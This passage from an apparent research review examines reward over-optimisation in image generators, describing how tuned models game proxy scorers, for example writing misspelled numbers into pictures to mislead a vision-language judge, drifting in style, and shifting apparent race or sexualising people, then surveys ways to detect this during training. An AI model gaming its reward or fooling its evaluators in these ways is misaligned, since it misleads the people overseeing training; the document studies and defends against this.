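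The same paper measured the effect on language models that summarise Reddit posts. It covers the three methods, seven values of β and models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. As the models moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak constraint, they did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest was more robust. IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one, deteriorated less than the other two methods.

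For a given model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs during training was clearly related to the quality of the summaries. A developer who trained until the loss levelled off could therefore go well past the best model.

The paper states that over-optimisation problems have persisted in image generators too, but it doesn't measure a curve for them. Diffusion-DPO has the same weak point, because the network can lower its loss by becoming slightly worse at denoising preferred pictures and much worse at denoising rejected ones. A similar rise and fall in quality is therefore plausible, but the language-model results can't establish where the peak would be for images. Developers could find it by training Diffusion-DPO at several values of β, saving checkpoints during training and having people compare the pictures.

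## What over-optimised images look like, and how strong the evidence is

Over-optimised images look different depending on the reward. Training on one reward can turn photographs into paintings, while training on another can turn a storybook illustration into a photograph. Nobody asked for either change in the prompt, but each raises the score or at least doesn't lower it. Some damage is obvious from one sample, but much of it is a matter of degree or taste, so it matters who or what judged the images.

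### Colour, texture and style

Over-optimisation is easiest to interpret when the reward measures something simple. Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts naming 398 kinds of animal and used the size of the compressed image file as the reward. When they rewarded small files, the model removed the backgrounds and smoothed the rest. When they rewarded large files, it added sharp edges and fine noise, which are hard to compress. With enough training, the animals disappeared, leaving only noise.

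Optimising for file size shows how far training can move images away from their subject when the reward doesn't depend on that subject. It isn't an example of a sensible proxy failing, because nobody would use file size to measure quality.

Optimising for the LAION aesthetic predictor produced a milder change. Training on 45 common animals turned naturalistic pictures into artistic drawings. This reflected the human ratings in the predictor's training data, where the highest-rated images were mostly artworks, but it is a poor result for users who want photographs. Scores also rose for animals outside the training prompts and, to a lesser extent, for everyday objects such as toasters, so a change of style can spread well beyond those prompts.

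Style can change even when the reward is about content. In another experiment, Black and colleagues rewarded pictures of animals doing human activities, such as a dolphin riding a bike, for matching their prompts. The pictures matched much better after training, but nearly all also became more cartoon-like or artistic. This may be because such scenes usually appear as illustrations in the generator's original training data, or because the scorer recognises simple cartoons more easily. The cartoon style would be an exploit only in the second case.

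Hong and colleagues found that training on HPS, a preference model, gave vivid backgrounds and over-saturated, unrealistic pictures. Training on ImageReward by following its gradient led to the grainy, excessive detail described earlier.

Over-optimised images can also drift towards realism. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, from the company behind the Arena leaderboard, includes a prompt for an image in the style of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow. The untuned FLUX.2-dev kept to that style, but the tuned model moved towards a cinematic photograph. Its reward included a preference model trained on Arena's votes, and photographic pictures may have won more of those votes.

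### Writing in the picture

One odd exploit arose when Black and colleagues tried to teach an image generator to count. They used prompts of the form "n animals" and had LLaVA, a vision-language model, describe each image. The reward was the similarity in meaning between the description and the prompt, measured by BERTScore recall. This score matches each word of the prompt to the most similar word in the description, then averages the similarities.

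The score depends only on LLaVA's description of the picture, so a generator can earn a high score by drawing six turtles, or by drawing any number of turtles and getting the word "six" into the description. The tuned model did the latter, and in one picture it drew eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

Researchers call this a *typographic attack*, in which writing inside an image misleads a model about what the image shows. Usually a person adds the writing on purpose, but here it emerged from training, although nothing in the method directed the generator towards lettering. The words are misspelled because Stable Diffusion 1.4 is very poor at rendering words, but they evidently still misled LLaVA.

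Black and colleagues show examples but don't say how often this happened, and both the generator and the scorer are now old. A current vision-language model might count the turtles correctly, but the weakness could remain in any scorer whose answer can be affected by text in a picture.

Unwanted writing also appears in much newer models. The Arena team examined 205 failures of a tuned FLUX.2-dev and found two recurring problems: garbled or unrequested text, and the drift towards photographs. In one example, the tuned model covers a napkin with meaningless letters, although the prompt didn't call for any text. The cause may differ from that in the turtle case, since this reward didn't depend on a written description of the picture.

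Rewarding legible text can degrade the rest of the image. *GDRO* (2026), which proposes an alternative to Flow-GRPO, shows images that all receive the full reward of 1.0 for their text but differ greatly in quality. In the worst, the text dominates and most other detail is gone. This fits the edit-distance reward described earlier, because large, plain letters are easy for the software to read.

*GDRO* also reports human ratings, which the earlier lettering experiments lacked. In its study, 21 people judged 20 groups of four pictures, choosing the best of each group for text accuracy, match with the prompt and general quality. *GDRO* concludes from the votes that Flow-GRPO had lost both quality and agreement with the prompt. The study is small and comes from a team with a competing method, but it suggests that people can see the damage that automatic scorers detect.

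### Malformed objects and simpler scenes

Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the same generator, Janus-Pro-1B, with four reward settings: HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, the prompt-matching judge ORM, and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. Janus-Pro-1B has about a billion parameters and builds a picture from a sequence of image tokens, much as a language model builds a text, instead of removing noise. Training lasted three passes through the prompts, or about 3,000 steps.

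Eight scores were tracked during training. HPS, PickScore, the aesthetic score and DeQA mainly measure appearance or preference. Grounding DINO, ORM and VQAScore measure content, and UnifiedReward covers both. VQAScore is based on a vision-language model's answer about whether the picture shows what the prompt describes.

| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | What the pictures looked like |
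|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Grounding DINO, ORM | Vivid, over-saturated, objects less accurate |
| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | Steadier, moderate gains | Milder trade-offs | Still saturated and unrealistic |

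PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent upward trend under any setting. The HPS run was the least stable. Its scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200, so Hong and colleagues plot the run only up to that point.

Simpler scenes are what would be expected from these rewards. A detector finds a large object on a plain background more easily than a small one in a crowded street, so removing the street can raise the score. The resulting image may match the prompt better but look dull.

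The pictures also contained malformed objects under all four settings. Hong and colleagues show bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Their test of clean and defective pictures showed that the rewards often don't penalise such defects. Combining HPS with the detector doesn't help much if neither reliably gives a bent racket a lower score.

It's less clear that training caused the defects. Hong and colleagues identified them by looking at the pictures and don't report how often the untuned model made the same mistakes. Their main examples compare models trained on existing rewards with models trained on those rewards plus their defect score, so these examples can't show whether the untuned model was any better.

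Their benchmark results make the interpretation even harder. WISE tests whether a generator can work out what a prompt refers to. For example, it should draw mooncakes for the prompt "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival". GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, grades each picture for consistency with the intended meaning (70% of the overall score), realism (20%) and aesthetic quality (10%).

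Hong and colleagues ran the benchmark on Janus-Pro-1B and the larger Janus-Pro-7B. The table also includes the faithfulness score from EvalAlign, another benchmark graded by a model. This score measures how believable the things in the picture are.

| Training reward | WISE overall, 1B | WISE realism, 1B | Faithfulness, 1B | WISE overall, 7B | WISE realism, 7B | Faithfulness, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
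| Untuned | 0.278 | 0.355 | 0.764 | 0.469 | 0.547 | 0.869 |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.757 | 0.451 | 0.475 | 0.854 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.329 | 0.410 | 0.783 | 0.469 | 0.517 | 0.896 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.475 | 0.756 | 0.485 | 0.580 | 0.861 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.379 | 0.481 | 0.784 | 0.516 | 0.570 | 0.896 |

For the small model, every reward raised both the overall WISE score and realism. The model trained on HPS, which produced garish colours, scored 0.359, compared with 0.278 for the untuned model. The faithfulness score barely changed. Judging by these scores, the rewards seem to have failed to correct the malformed objects rather than caused them.

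Training the larger model on HPS, by contrast, lowered its overall score and cut realism from 0.547 to 0.475, while the aesthetic grade rose from 0.553 to 0.653. This pattern is much closer to what over-optimisation should look like.

A weak generator probably has more to gain from a flawed reward than a strong generator does. If it often draws the wrong thing, even a crude signal can help, but a stronger generator already does most of what it could learn from the reward. Gao and colleagues similarly found that their larger language model gained less from tuning than the smaller one.

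I wouldn't rely heavily on either column of WISE scores, because GPT-4o is another automatic judge and may overlook malformed hands. Consistency also makes up most of the overall score, so a picture with the right subject can score well despite several bad defects.

### Missing content and repeated pictures

Preference tuning can also make a generator worse at following the prompt, as the lower GenEval scores for FLUX.1-dev showed. In the Arena experiments, when FLUX.2-dev was trained on preference alone, its images drifted towards generic decoration and sometimes left out things requested in the prompt.

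Rewarding content alone caused different problems. In the Arena paper, a language model turned each prompt into a list of yes/no questions, and the reward was the share that a vision-language model answered with yes. With only this reward, the pictures lost detail and sometimes the requested style or scenery. The reward doesn't depend on how well the generator draws each item. The questions do cover style, but a picture can lose a few answers on style and still score higher by gaining more on objects.

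Adding the preference reward to the checklist brought back the requested items, but the model sometimes overdid them. One prompt was for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The tuned model drew the steam but also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The horse makes the toys easier to recognise, so it probably helps with the checklist, but it spoils the idea of toys that appear only in steam.

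The loss of variety is harder to see because each picture may look fine on its own. Liu and colleagues' PickScore run without a KL penalty produced nearly identical pictures from different starting noise. Hong and colleagues also report less diverse pictures after training on the detector or ORM, though this seems to rest on their own inspection of the images.

Even a reward model that scored each picture perfectly would have this effect, because without a penalty the best policy is to produce the highest-scoring picture every time. The reward model's flaws only determine which picture that is.

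### How reward optimisation changes people

A prompt such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital" does not specify the doctor's race or gender. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether optimising a reward changes these characteristics anyway, and whether it makes pictures of people more sexual.

They did not retrain the generators. They used three models that make a picture in a single step, SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α, and adjusted the starting noise instead. If G is the generator, ε the noise, c the prompt and R the reward, each update is

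ε ← ε + η · ∇[K(ε) + λ · R(G(ε, c), c)]

where the gradient is taken with respect to the noise, η is the step size, K is a regularisation term and λ sets the strength of the reward. This resembles direct reward backpropagation, except that the gradient changes the noise behind one picture instead of the weights behind all of them. The generator learns nothing, so the experiment shows which direction the reward pushes a picture in.

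To test race, Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for noise that produced a person of a particular group from a neutral prompt. They then optimised the noise and used CLIP to classify the person before and after by comparing each image with photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender. As a baseline, they used a score that rewards only fine detail, because it was not trained on people's choices.

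| Score optimised | Black people classified as White afterwards | White people still classified as White |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 86.1% | 99.1% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 96.7% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 86.6% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 78.4% |
| Aesthetic score | 5.7% | 63.6% |
| Fine-detail baseline | 10.4% | 90.3% |

The effect of HPS and ImageReward is far larger than the baseline, so it can't come from noise optimisation alone. When Abdel Magid and colleagues minimised HPS instead, the classifier labelled only 23.6% of the Black people as White. PickScore and the aesthetic score behaved differently, so the effect comes from particular reward models, not from preference optimisation in general. Optimising ImageReward also changed the classified gender from female to male in more than 39% of cases.

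PickScore's main problem was sexualisation. The prompts named the person's race and gender, as in "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". After optimisation with PickScore, the share of pictures that a classifier labelled as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The examples include undressing, sexualised poses and nudity that the prompts didn't request.

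Abdel Magid and colleagues looked for the cause by scoring sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of White people highest, even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest". For occupations, scores tended to be higher when the person's gender matched the majority in American employment statistics. However, men scored higher in many mostly female occupations, with no comparable cases of women scoring higher in mostly male ones.

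This suggests that the reward models have learned what pictures usually look like as well as which pictures are good. An optimiser turns a slightly higher score for typical pictures into nearly uniform output. If a reward model scored White faces only slightly higher, the difference would hardly matter when ranking two random pictures, but following the score's gradient for many steps can change the apparent race of the person shown.

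The percentages depend on automatic classifiers. Optimising CLIP or a model derived from it could change a CLIP-based classifier's output more than it changes the apparent race. That can't easily explain the ImageReward result, since ImageReward is built on BLIP and the sample pictures show visible changes. The matched pictures also differ in small ways besides race and gender, such as earrings or facial hair.

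Fine-tuning might not have effects of the same size, because an update to the weights must work across many prompts, and a penalty or extra training data can limit the change. But Zhang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction when policy-gradient training on ImageReward made the spread of skin tones less even. Abdel Magid and colleagues also cite an analysis that found racial and gender preferences in the HPS and PickScore datasets and examined how preference tuning affects bias in video generation.

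### When people prefer the tuned model

When people compare the results, they often find that moderate reward tuning makes pictures better.

Xu and colleagues report that human evaluators preferred ReFL, their gradient method, to the other methods tested, which selected or reweighted training examples. To guard against overfitting, they scaled the reward loss and kept training on ordinary captioned pictures alongside it. They also applied the reward at a random point in the last quarter of denoising, because using only the final step made training unstable and gave bad results.

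Their result is hard to reconcile with ReFL's low human ranking in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. The two studies used different training and compared ReFL with different methods. ReFL may have over-optimised its reward in Zhang and colleagues' study, although neither study can establish this.

Wu and colleagues' early-stopped Stable Diffusion XL supports moderate tuning more directly, because people compared it with the original generator and usually preferred it.

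Black and colleagues also stopped early, looking through each method's checkpoints and choosing the last one before the pictures began to deteriorate. In one test, they trained on ImageReward with four prompts and used the aesthetic score as a check. The aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" fell within 25,000 scored pictures, but the samples at 20,000 still looked good. They describe the over-optimisation as neither severe nor unreasonably fast.

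Published samples therefore tend to show reward tuning at its best, since researchers have usually chosen when to stop training. In papers about reward hacking, the incentive is the opposite, because the examples need to show clear damage. Neither kind of paper provides much evidence of how often an ordinary training run goes wrong.

### Large current generators

Most of these experiments use generators that are small or several years old. In their survey of GRPO methods for images, video and other media, Liu and colleagues write that visual reward models are especially prone to exploitation. The Arena study gives more specific evidence on two large image generators, FLUX.2-dev (32 billion parameters) and Ideogram 4 (9.3 billion).

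Its researchers trained FLUX.2-dev separately on two preference models, PickScore and their own model built from Arena votes. In both cases the reward kept rising while quality soon levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in language models; here it appears in a large image generator, with a preference model trained on far more data than ImageReward was.

The researchers saved five checkpoints from each run and compared them with the untuned generator on 1,000 prompts. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the pairs of images, and its judgments determined which checkpoint counted as best. GPT-5.4 then judged the same images. A win rate of 50% means the judge rated the tuned and untuned models equally good.

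| Generator | Preference model used as reward | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | Arena votes | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| FLUX.2-dev | PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Ideogram 4 | Arena votes | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| Ideogram 4 | PickScore | 33.4% | 40.3% |

Even at its best checkpoint, preference training alone gave FLUX.2-dev no clear improvement. Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the Arena-trained model about equal to the original, while GPT-5.4 rated it clearly worse. Their ratings were reversed for the PickScore-trained model. With 1,000 prompts, chance accounts for about three percentage points either way, so it doesn't explain this disagreement. Using only one judge could have led to the wrong conclusion about which reward was safer.

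The results for Ideogram 4 are much worse, according to both judges, even though the researchers had added a reward for correct lettering after finding that tuning could badly damage the model's ability to write text. Ideogram 4 was also the better generator to begin with. Together with the results for Janus-Pro, this hints that a preference reward damages strong generators more easily, but two pairs of models are too few to be sure, and the training settings differed.

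Adding more rewards didn't necessarily help. An existing recipe that combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP, with detector and lettering rewards at some stages, won only 29.0% of comparisons against the untuned FLUX.2-dev, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge.

The Arena team's own combination of preference and content rewards did much better, and human voters confirmed the improvement. On the Arena leaderboard, users choose between pictures without knowing which models made them, and their votes determine each model's Elo rating. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1132.8 to 1202.1, which means the tuned model would win about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. Ideogram 4 rose from 1204 to 1223.5, or about 53%. The reported margins of error are about 13 or 14 points for three of these ratings and 4 for the untuned Ideogram 4, so the first gain is clear and the second is less certain.

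These results are among the best human evidence on reward tuning because the users were strangers judging images made from their own prompts. But the conditions favoured the method, since the training prompts, most of the preference data and the final votes all came from Arena's users, and the company was testing its own work. The researchers ran each experiment with only one random seed.

The public vote didn't include the models trained on preference alone, so the leaderboard gains are based on human ratings, while the evidence of decline comes from two vision-language models.

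### Who judged the damage

Most of the evidence has the same imbalance. The table lists the main kinds of damage, the generator that showed each one, and how the researchers established it.

| Damage | Generator | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise, changed style, false numbers written in the picture | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Black and colleagues' own inspection |
| Grainy, excessive detail | Stable Diffusion 2 | Zhang and colleagues' inspection, plus people ranking the tuned models |
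| Dominant text, lost detail | A model trained with Flow-GRPO | 21 people in the *GDRO* study |
| Over-saturation, simple scenes, malformed objects | Janus-Pro-1B and 7B | Hong and colleagues' inspection and automatic scores |
| Near-identical pictures | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Liu and colleagues' comparison of samples |
| Changed race or gender, sexualisation | Three one-step generators | Automatic classifiers |
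| Missing content, unrequested text, drift towards photographs | FLUX.2-dev | The Arena team's inspection and two vision-language models |

For some of this damage, a panel of raters would add very little, because anyone can see that a picture of pure noise no longer shows an animal, or that a picture has eight turtles instead of six. One example is enough to prove that the exploit exists, but not that it is common.

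Saturated colours and changes of style are partly a matter of taste, because many people like vivid pictures. HPS was trained on people's choices, so a judge who dislikes the result may have different taste from the annotators. Malformed objects are less a matter of taste, but the evidence lacks a count of defects before and after training.

An automatic score can also fall without the images getting worse. If HPS falls while a detector reward rises, for example, the images may only have lost the bright colours that HPS rewards. The evidence of damage is stronger when several quite different scores fall together and people can see the fault, as in the lettering experiments.

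The human comparisons mostly test models that researchers had already chosen as their best. They show that moderate tuning can work, but leave it uncertain when in training image quality peaks. To settle this, people would need to compare many checkpoints from a single training run with the original generator, from the first improvement through to the decline. None of these studies appears to include such a test.

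## How to detect over-optimisation during training

A developer who watches only the proxy reward won't notice over-optimisation. Developers can also track scores that the generator wasn't trained on, the variety of its pictures, its distance from the reference model, disagreement among reward models, and people's comparisons of saved checkpoints.

### Why the proxy can't show the peak

In the earlier invented example, weakening the KL penalty filled the output with exploits, which had a proxy reward of 3 and a true value of −2. Suppose those pictures had a true value of 3 instead. The proxy would then be perfect, and the pictures would improve throughout training. Yet every proxy reward and KL divergence would be the same as before. A rule that uses only these numbers can't distinguish the two cases, so it can't find the turning point.

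Researchers sometimes choose checkpoints by the proxy reward. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, they counted how many of the tuned model's pictures scored higher than the original model's on the training reward, and kept the earliest checkpoint at which this count peaked. They note that a better reward model therefore helps with both training and choosing the checkpoint.

A flawed reward model also does harm both when it trains the generative model and when it is used to choose a checkpoint. Kim and colleagues' reward mainly measured how well a picture matched its prompt. After reinforcement learning on this reward, annotators found that the pictures matched their prompts much better but had lost some quality. Choosing the checkpoint by the same reward could not correct this.

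### Held-out metrics

A held-out metric is a score that took no part in training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, plotted such metrics against the training reward, a test they call cross-reward generalisation. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who compared ReFL with DRaFT.) Their main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4:

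| Training reward | Training prompts | Held-out metric |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 45 animals | ImageReward |
| HPSv2 | 802 prompts from HPSv2's dataset | PickScore |
| PickScore | 45 animals | HPSv2 |

The plots show the training reward on the horizontal axis instead of the number of training steps, so that methods that learn at different speeds can be compared fairly. DDPO over-optimised more with 100 updates per round of pictures than with 2, although it also learned faster.

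If the held-out metric falls while the proxy reward rises, quality may have passed its peak. Zhang and colleagues also treat a slow rise in the held-out metric as a sign of over-optimisation. That is weaker evidence, because selecting on any noisy score improves the score more than it improves quality.

The choice of metric matters a great deal. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, the test of objects, colours, numbers and positions, for 2,000 steps without a KL penalty:

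| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval (training reward) | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| CLIP score | 28.2 | 28.4 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.92 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.07 | 4.80 |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 6.73 |
| Variety | 21.84 | 15.6 |

A developer who checked only the CLIP score would have seen no problem. The score mostly measures how well the picture matches the prompt, which GenEval also rewards, so it's a poor check on how the picture looks.

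The changes in different rows aren't directly comparable because each score has its own scale. To put them on the same scale, a developer can calculate, for each score, the percentage of prompts for which the tuned model's picture scores higher than the reference model's. At 50%, neither model has an overall advantage on that score.

A metric can also stay level because it doesn't respond to the damage. Hong and colleagues tested metrics on 202 pairs of clean and defective pictures. MANIQA, an image-quality network, scored the clean picture higher in only 80 pairs, while ArtifactReward, their own defect score, did so in 161. ArtifactReward did not rise meaningfully during training on any of the existing rewards, even where preference or content scores improved. A defect score is therefore a useful addition, but Hong and colleagues developed theirs from only about 200 examples, and it may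 be less accurate on other kinds of picture.

### Why held-out metrics can fail together

PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned versions of OpenCLIP-H, an open version of CLIP, so a texture that distorts the features this network extracts may raise both scores. Zhang and colleagues ran two tests in which they trained on one of these models and evaluated on the other. These tests are therefore weaker than the one in which they trained on the aesthetic score and evaluated on ImageReward, which is built on BLIP.

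Using many metrics doesn't solve this if they are closely related. *ROCM* (2025), which tunes consistency models, a fast type of image generator, uses six automatic scores, but four are based on CLIP and the other two on BLIP.

A simple formula shows how much related metrics add. Suppose K metrics have equally large errors, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging this number of independent metrics:

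K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Four metrics with a correlation of 0.8 (an invented value) are equivalent to 1.18 independent metrics, so the other three add very little to the first. Even an unlimited number of such metrics would be equivalent to only 1.25 independent ones.

Metrics with different backbones can also rise together if they reward the same image features. When Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-7B on an object detector's score, the score from ORM, a model that judges whether an image matches its prompt, rose too. Both give high scores to pictures with easily recognisable objects.

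*Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with taste in inpainting, where a generator fills in a missing region of a picture. For every prompt, each of nine public scorers picked the best and worst of 16 candidates. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train a separate model on each scorer's choices, and evaluated every model with all nine scorers and GPT-4.

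For BrushNet, one of the two inpainting generators, six of the nine public scorers gave the model trained on HPSv2's choices a higher score than the one trained on PickScore's choices. Even HPSv3, which doesn't use CLIP, scored it higher. But GPT-4 rated the HPSv2-trained model 79.9 and the PickScore-trained model 82.7, compared with 79.4 for the untuned generator. On a second benchmark, the public scorers again split six to three, and GPT-4 again rated the PickScore-trained model higher.

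Shen and colleagues attribute this to differences in which images the two scorers rate highly. HPSv2 tends to give higher scores to bright lighting, rich detail and vivid colours, while PickScore tends to do the opposite. BrushNet's pictures are already vivid, so PickScore suits it better. The other generator, FLUX.1 Fill, makes plainer pictures, and GPT-4 preferred its HPSv2-trained version on both benchmarks.

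GPT-4 has its own biases, so its ratings can't establish which pictures people would prefer. But the experiment shows that a majority of public scorers can agree because they share a bias. It also shows that two scorers with the same backbone can have opposite biases, so a PickScore that holds steady during HPSv2 training still has some value as evidence.

Developers should choose held-out metrics based on both how they are built and what they measure. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes PickScore as tracking aesthetic appeal far more than fidelity to the prompt, and ImageReward as putting more emphasis on the prompt. A reasonable set would include one preference model built on CLIP, one on BLIP and one on a vision-language model, plus a content check and a defect score.

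Some harms need a separate detector, such as a safety classifier for nudity. Preference scores aren't designed to detect nudity, and optimising for PickScore can push pictures towards it, as described earlier. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) suggests that one reason is the notable number of unsafe prompts in PickScore's training data.

### Measuring the loss of variety

Metrics that score pictures one at a time can't detect a loss of variety. To measure it, He and colleagues generate a group of pictures for each prompt and pass them through DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network that turns each picture i into a list of features e_i. Their measure of variety is the average, over all pairs in the group, of the cosine distance

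1 − (e_i · e_j) / (|e_i| |e_j|)

The distance is 0 for two pictures whose features point in the same direction. (The 21.84 in the table must be multiplied by 100, because a cosine distance can't exceed 2.)

The average distance between pairs of pictures can hide duplicates. Suppose a group has three identical pictures and a fourth at a distance of 0.4 from each. Three of the six pairs have a distance of 0 and three have 0.4, so the average is 0.2. Four different pictures, each 0.2 from the others, have the same average. The average distance from each picture to its nearest neighbour distinguishes the two groups, because it is 0.1 in the first and 0.2 in the second.

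This measure doesn't depend on whether the pictures are good. Random artefacts or malformed objects can make pictures differ more, so variety may stay the same or rise while quality falls.

Some loss of variety is desirable. For the prompt "four wolves", a reference model might draw anything from two to six wolves. A tuned model that always draws four is less varied but better. Comparing variety only among the pictures from each model that match the prompt would allow for this.

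Comparing pictures for the same prompt can miss a style that has spread across prompts. Zhang and colleagues compared tuned models with aesthetic scores of about 7. AlignProp's pictures all had the same painting style. DDPO's looked like photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish". A developer can detect this by measuring the distances between pictures for different prompts and comparing them with the reference model's.

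### Distance from the reference model

Policy-gradient training with a KL penalty already computes an estimate of the KL divergence, so tracking it takes almost no extra computation. A sudden jump is a useful warning that the generator has moved towards images the reward model may not have been trained to score.

But the divergence measures how far the model has moved, not whether the pictures have become better or worse. A smaller gain in reward per unit of divergence doesn't indicate damage either. Along the tilted distributions described earlier, each small increase in KL divergence raises the mean proxy reward by β times that increase. As the penalty weakens, β falls, so each further nat adds less reward, whether the reward is perfect or flawed.

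*ROCM* reports the expected curve for an image model. As β decreased, performance first improved, then actual preference peaked and declined. The paper's user study, with 10 participants and 300 pairs of images, compared the best tuned models with those from an earlier method, so it doesn't show at which β people's preference would peak.

Such a curve doesn't give a universal limit on KL divergence, because the location of the peak depends on the reward model and the training method. A developer who repeats nearly the same training can use the divergence at which quality fell last time as a warning level. Results from Gao and colleagues give this a little support, since their two language models of different sizes peaked at almost the same divergence. A low divergence doesn't guarantee safety, because a heavy-tailed reward can rise enormously while the model hardly changes.

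### Disagreement among reward models

If a picture ranks near the top on the proxy but near the bottom on other scorers, it may be an exploit. He and colleagues turn this into a number. In a batch of B pictures, let w be the number of other pictures that a given picture beats under one scorer, divided by B. The disagreement score is

U = w under the proxy − average w under the auxiliary scorers

Suppose one picture in a batch of ten beats all nine others under the proxy, but beats only one under the first auxiliary scorer and two under the second. Its score is 0.90 − (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.75. A picture that beats eight others under all three scorers gets 0.80 − 0.80 = 0, so its high reward is not suspicious.

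The formula uses ranks, so the scorers don't need to share a scale. He et al. use the aesthetic score and ImageReward as auxiliaries, which both take little compute. They use the result to decide which pictures to penalise with a KL term, but it can also be used to monitor training.

The average disagreement over a batch is useless for monitoring. If no pictures tie, the average w in a batch of ten is 0.45 under every scorer, so the disagreements average to zero. A developer could instead track the share of pictures with a score above some limit, such as 0.5.

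Mixing in pictures from the reference model gives a clearer signal. Suppose a batch has five tuned and five reference pictures for the same prompt. If the proxy ranks the tuned pictures in the top five places and the auxiliaries rank them in the bottom five, their average w is 0.70 under the proxy and 0.20 under the auxiliaries, so the average disagreement is 0.50. This disagreement can grow as training goes on.

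Ties cause trouble with rewards that have a maximum, such as text accuracy. Once every picture gets the full reward, none beats any other under the proxy, so no disagreement score can be above zero. The pictures that the auxiliaries rank lowest still get the highest disagreement scores, but none would reach a fixed threshold above zero.

Scorers can disagree even when the model hasn't exploited any of them. A plain picture with perfectly spelled text may deserve both its high rank on text accuracy and its low rank on the aesthetic score. The measure also misses any defect that all the scorers overlook. The aesthetic score, which did badly in Hong and colleagues' test, is a weak check for malformed objects.

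### How easily a tiny change lowers the score

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, propose a signal that needs no second reward model. They measure how far the proxy falls when they change a picture slightly in the most damaging direction, and call the average fall *reward sharpness*:

sharpness = average of [r(x) − r(x − ρ · g/|g|)]

Here g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the picture's pixels, and ρ is the size of the change. For a small change, the fall in the score is about ρ|g|, so the measure is high when tiny changes have a large effect on the score. One would expect this of pictures that resemble adversarial examples.

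Researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and tracked the reward's sharpness. PickScore and ImageReward tended to be lower when the reward was sharper, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67 respectively.

Kim and Sim describe this as a link with human preference, but they measured preference only with these two scorers, and PickScore has the same backbone as HPSv2. Two quantities that both drift steadily during training will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. Kim and Sim also report that they kept the one-step version of the measure because it correlated best, so the reported correlation may be somewhat stronger than a fresh test would show.

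Sharpness should be most useful for detecting fine-grained patterns. It could miss a garish picture, which may keep its high score after any tiny change. Measuring sharpness also requires a reward with a usable gradient, which rules out edit distance and box counts.

### Asking people

People's judgements are the closest available measure of the true objective, but detecting small differences takes many of them. Suppose people prefer the tuned model's picture with probability p. The number of independent comparisons needed to distinguish this from an even split is approximately

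n = ((1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real preference, known as 80% power.

| True preference for the tuned model | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 50 |

At 15 seconds each, 780 comparisons take a little over three hours of work. This is practical at a few checkpoints but not after every training step. Testing five checkpoints against the reference model would take about 3,900 comparisons, or about 5,800 to keep the chance of any false alarm among the five tests below 5%.

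The judgements must be independent, and published studies often have fewer independent judgements than votes. Kim and colleagues had three annotators judge 60 sets of pictures for each comparison, giving 180 votes. If all the votes were independent, the study could reliably detect a preference of about 60% or more. If the three annotators always agreed, there would be only 60 independent judgements, and the study could reliably detect a preference of about 68% or more.

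A checkpoint can still beat the reference model long after quality has peaked. Comparing checkpoints directly with each other can reveal the decline with fewer human judgements. Suppose one checkpoint wins 62% of comparisons with the reference model and a later one wins 58%. Detecting this difference takes about 4,700 comparisons across the two tests. If people compare the two checkpoints directly, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that they will choose the earlier one about 54% of the time, and detecting that preference takes only about 1,130 comparisons.

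Raters who see one picture at a time can't notice that a model keeps producing similar pictures. Kim and colleagues showed their raters four pictures at a time, which makes repetition visible. Raters in a hurry can also overlook small defects, so it helps to ask them separately about the match with the prompt, malformed objects and overall preference.

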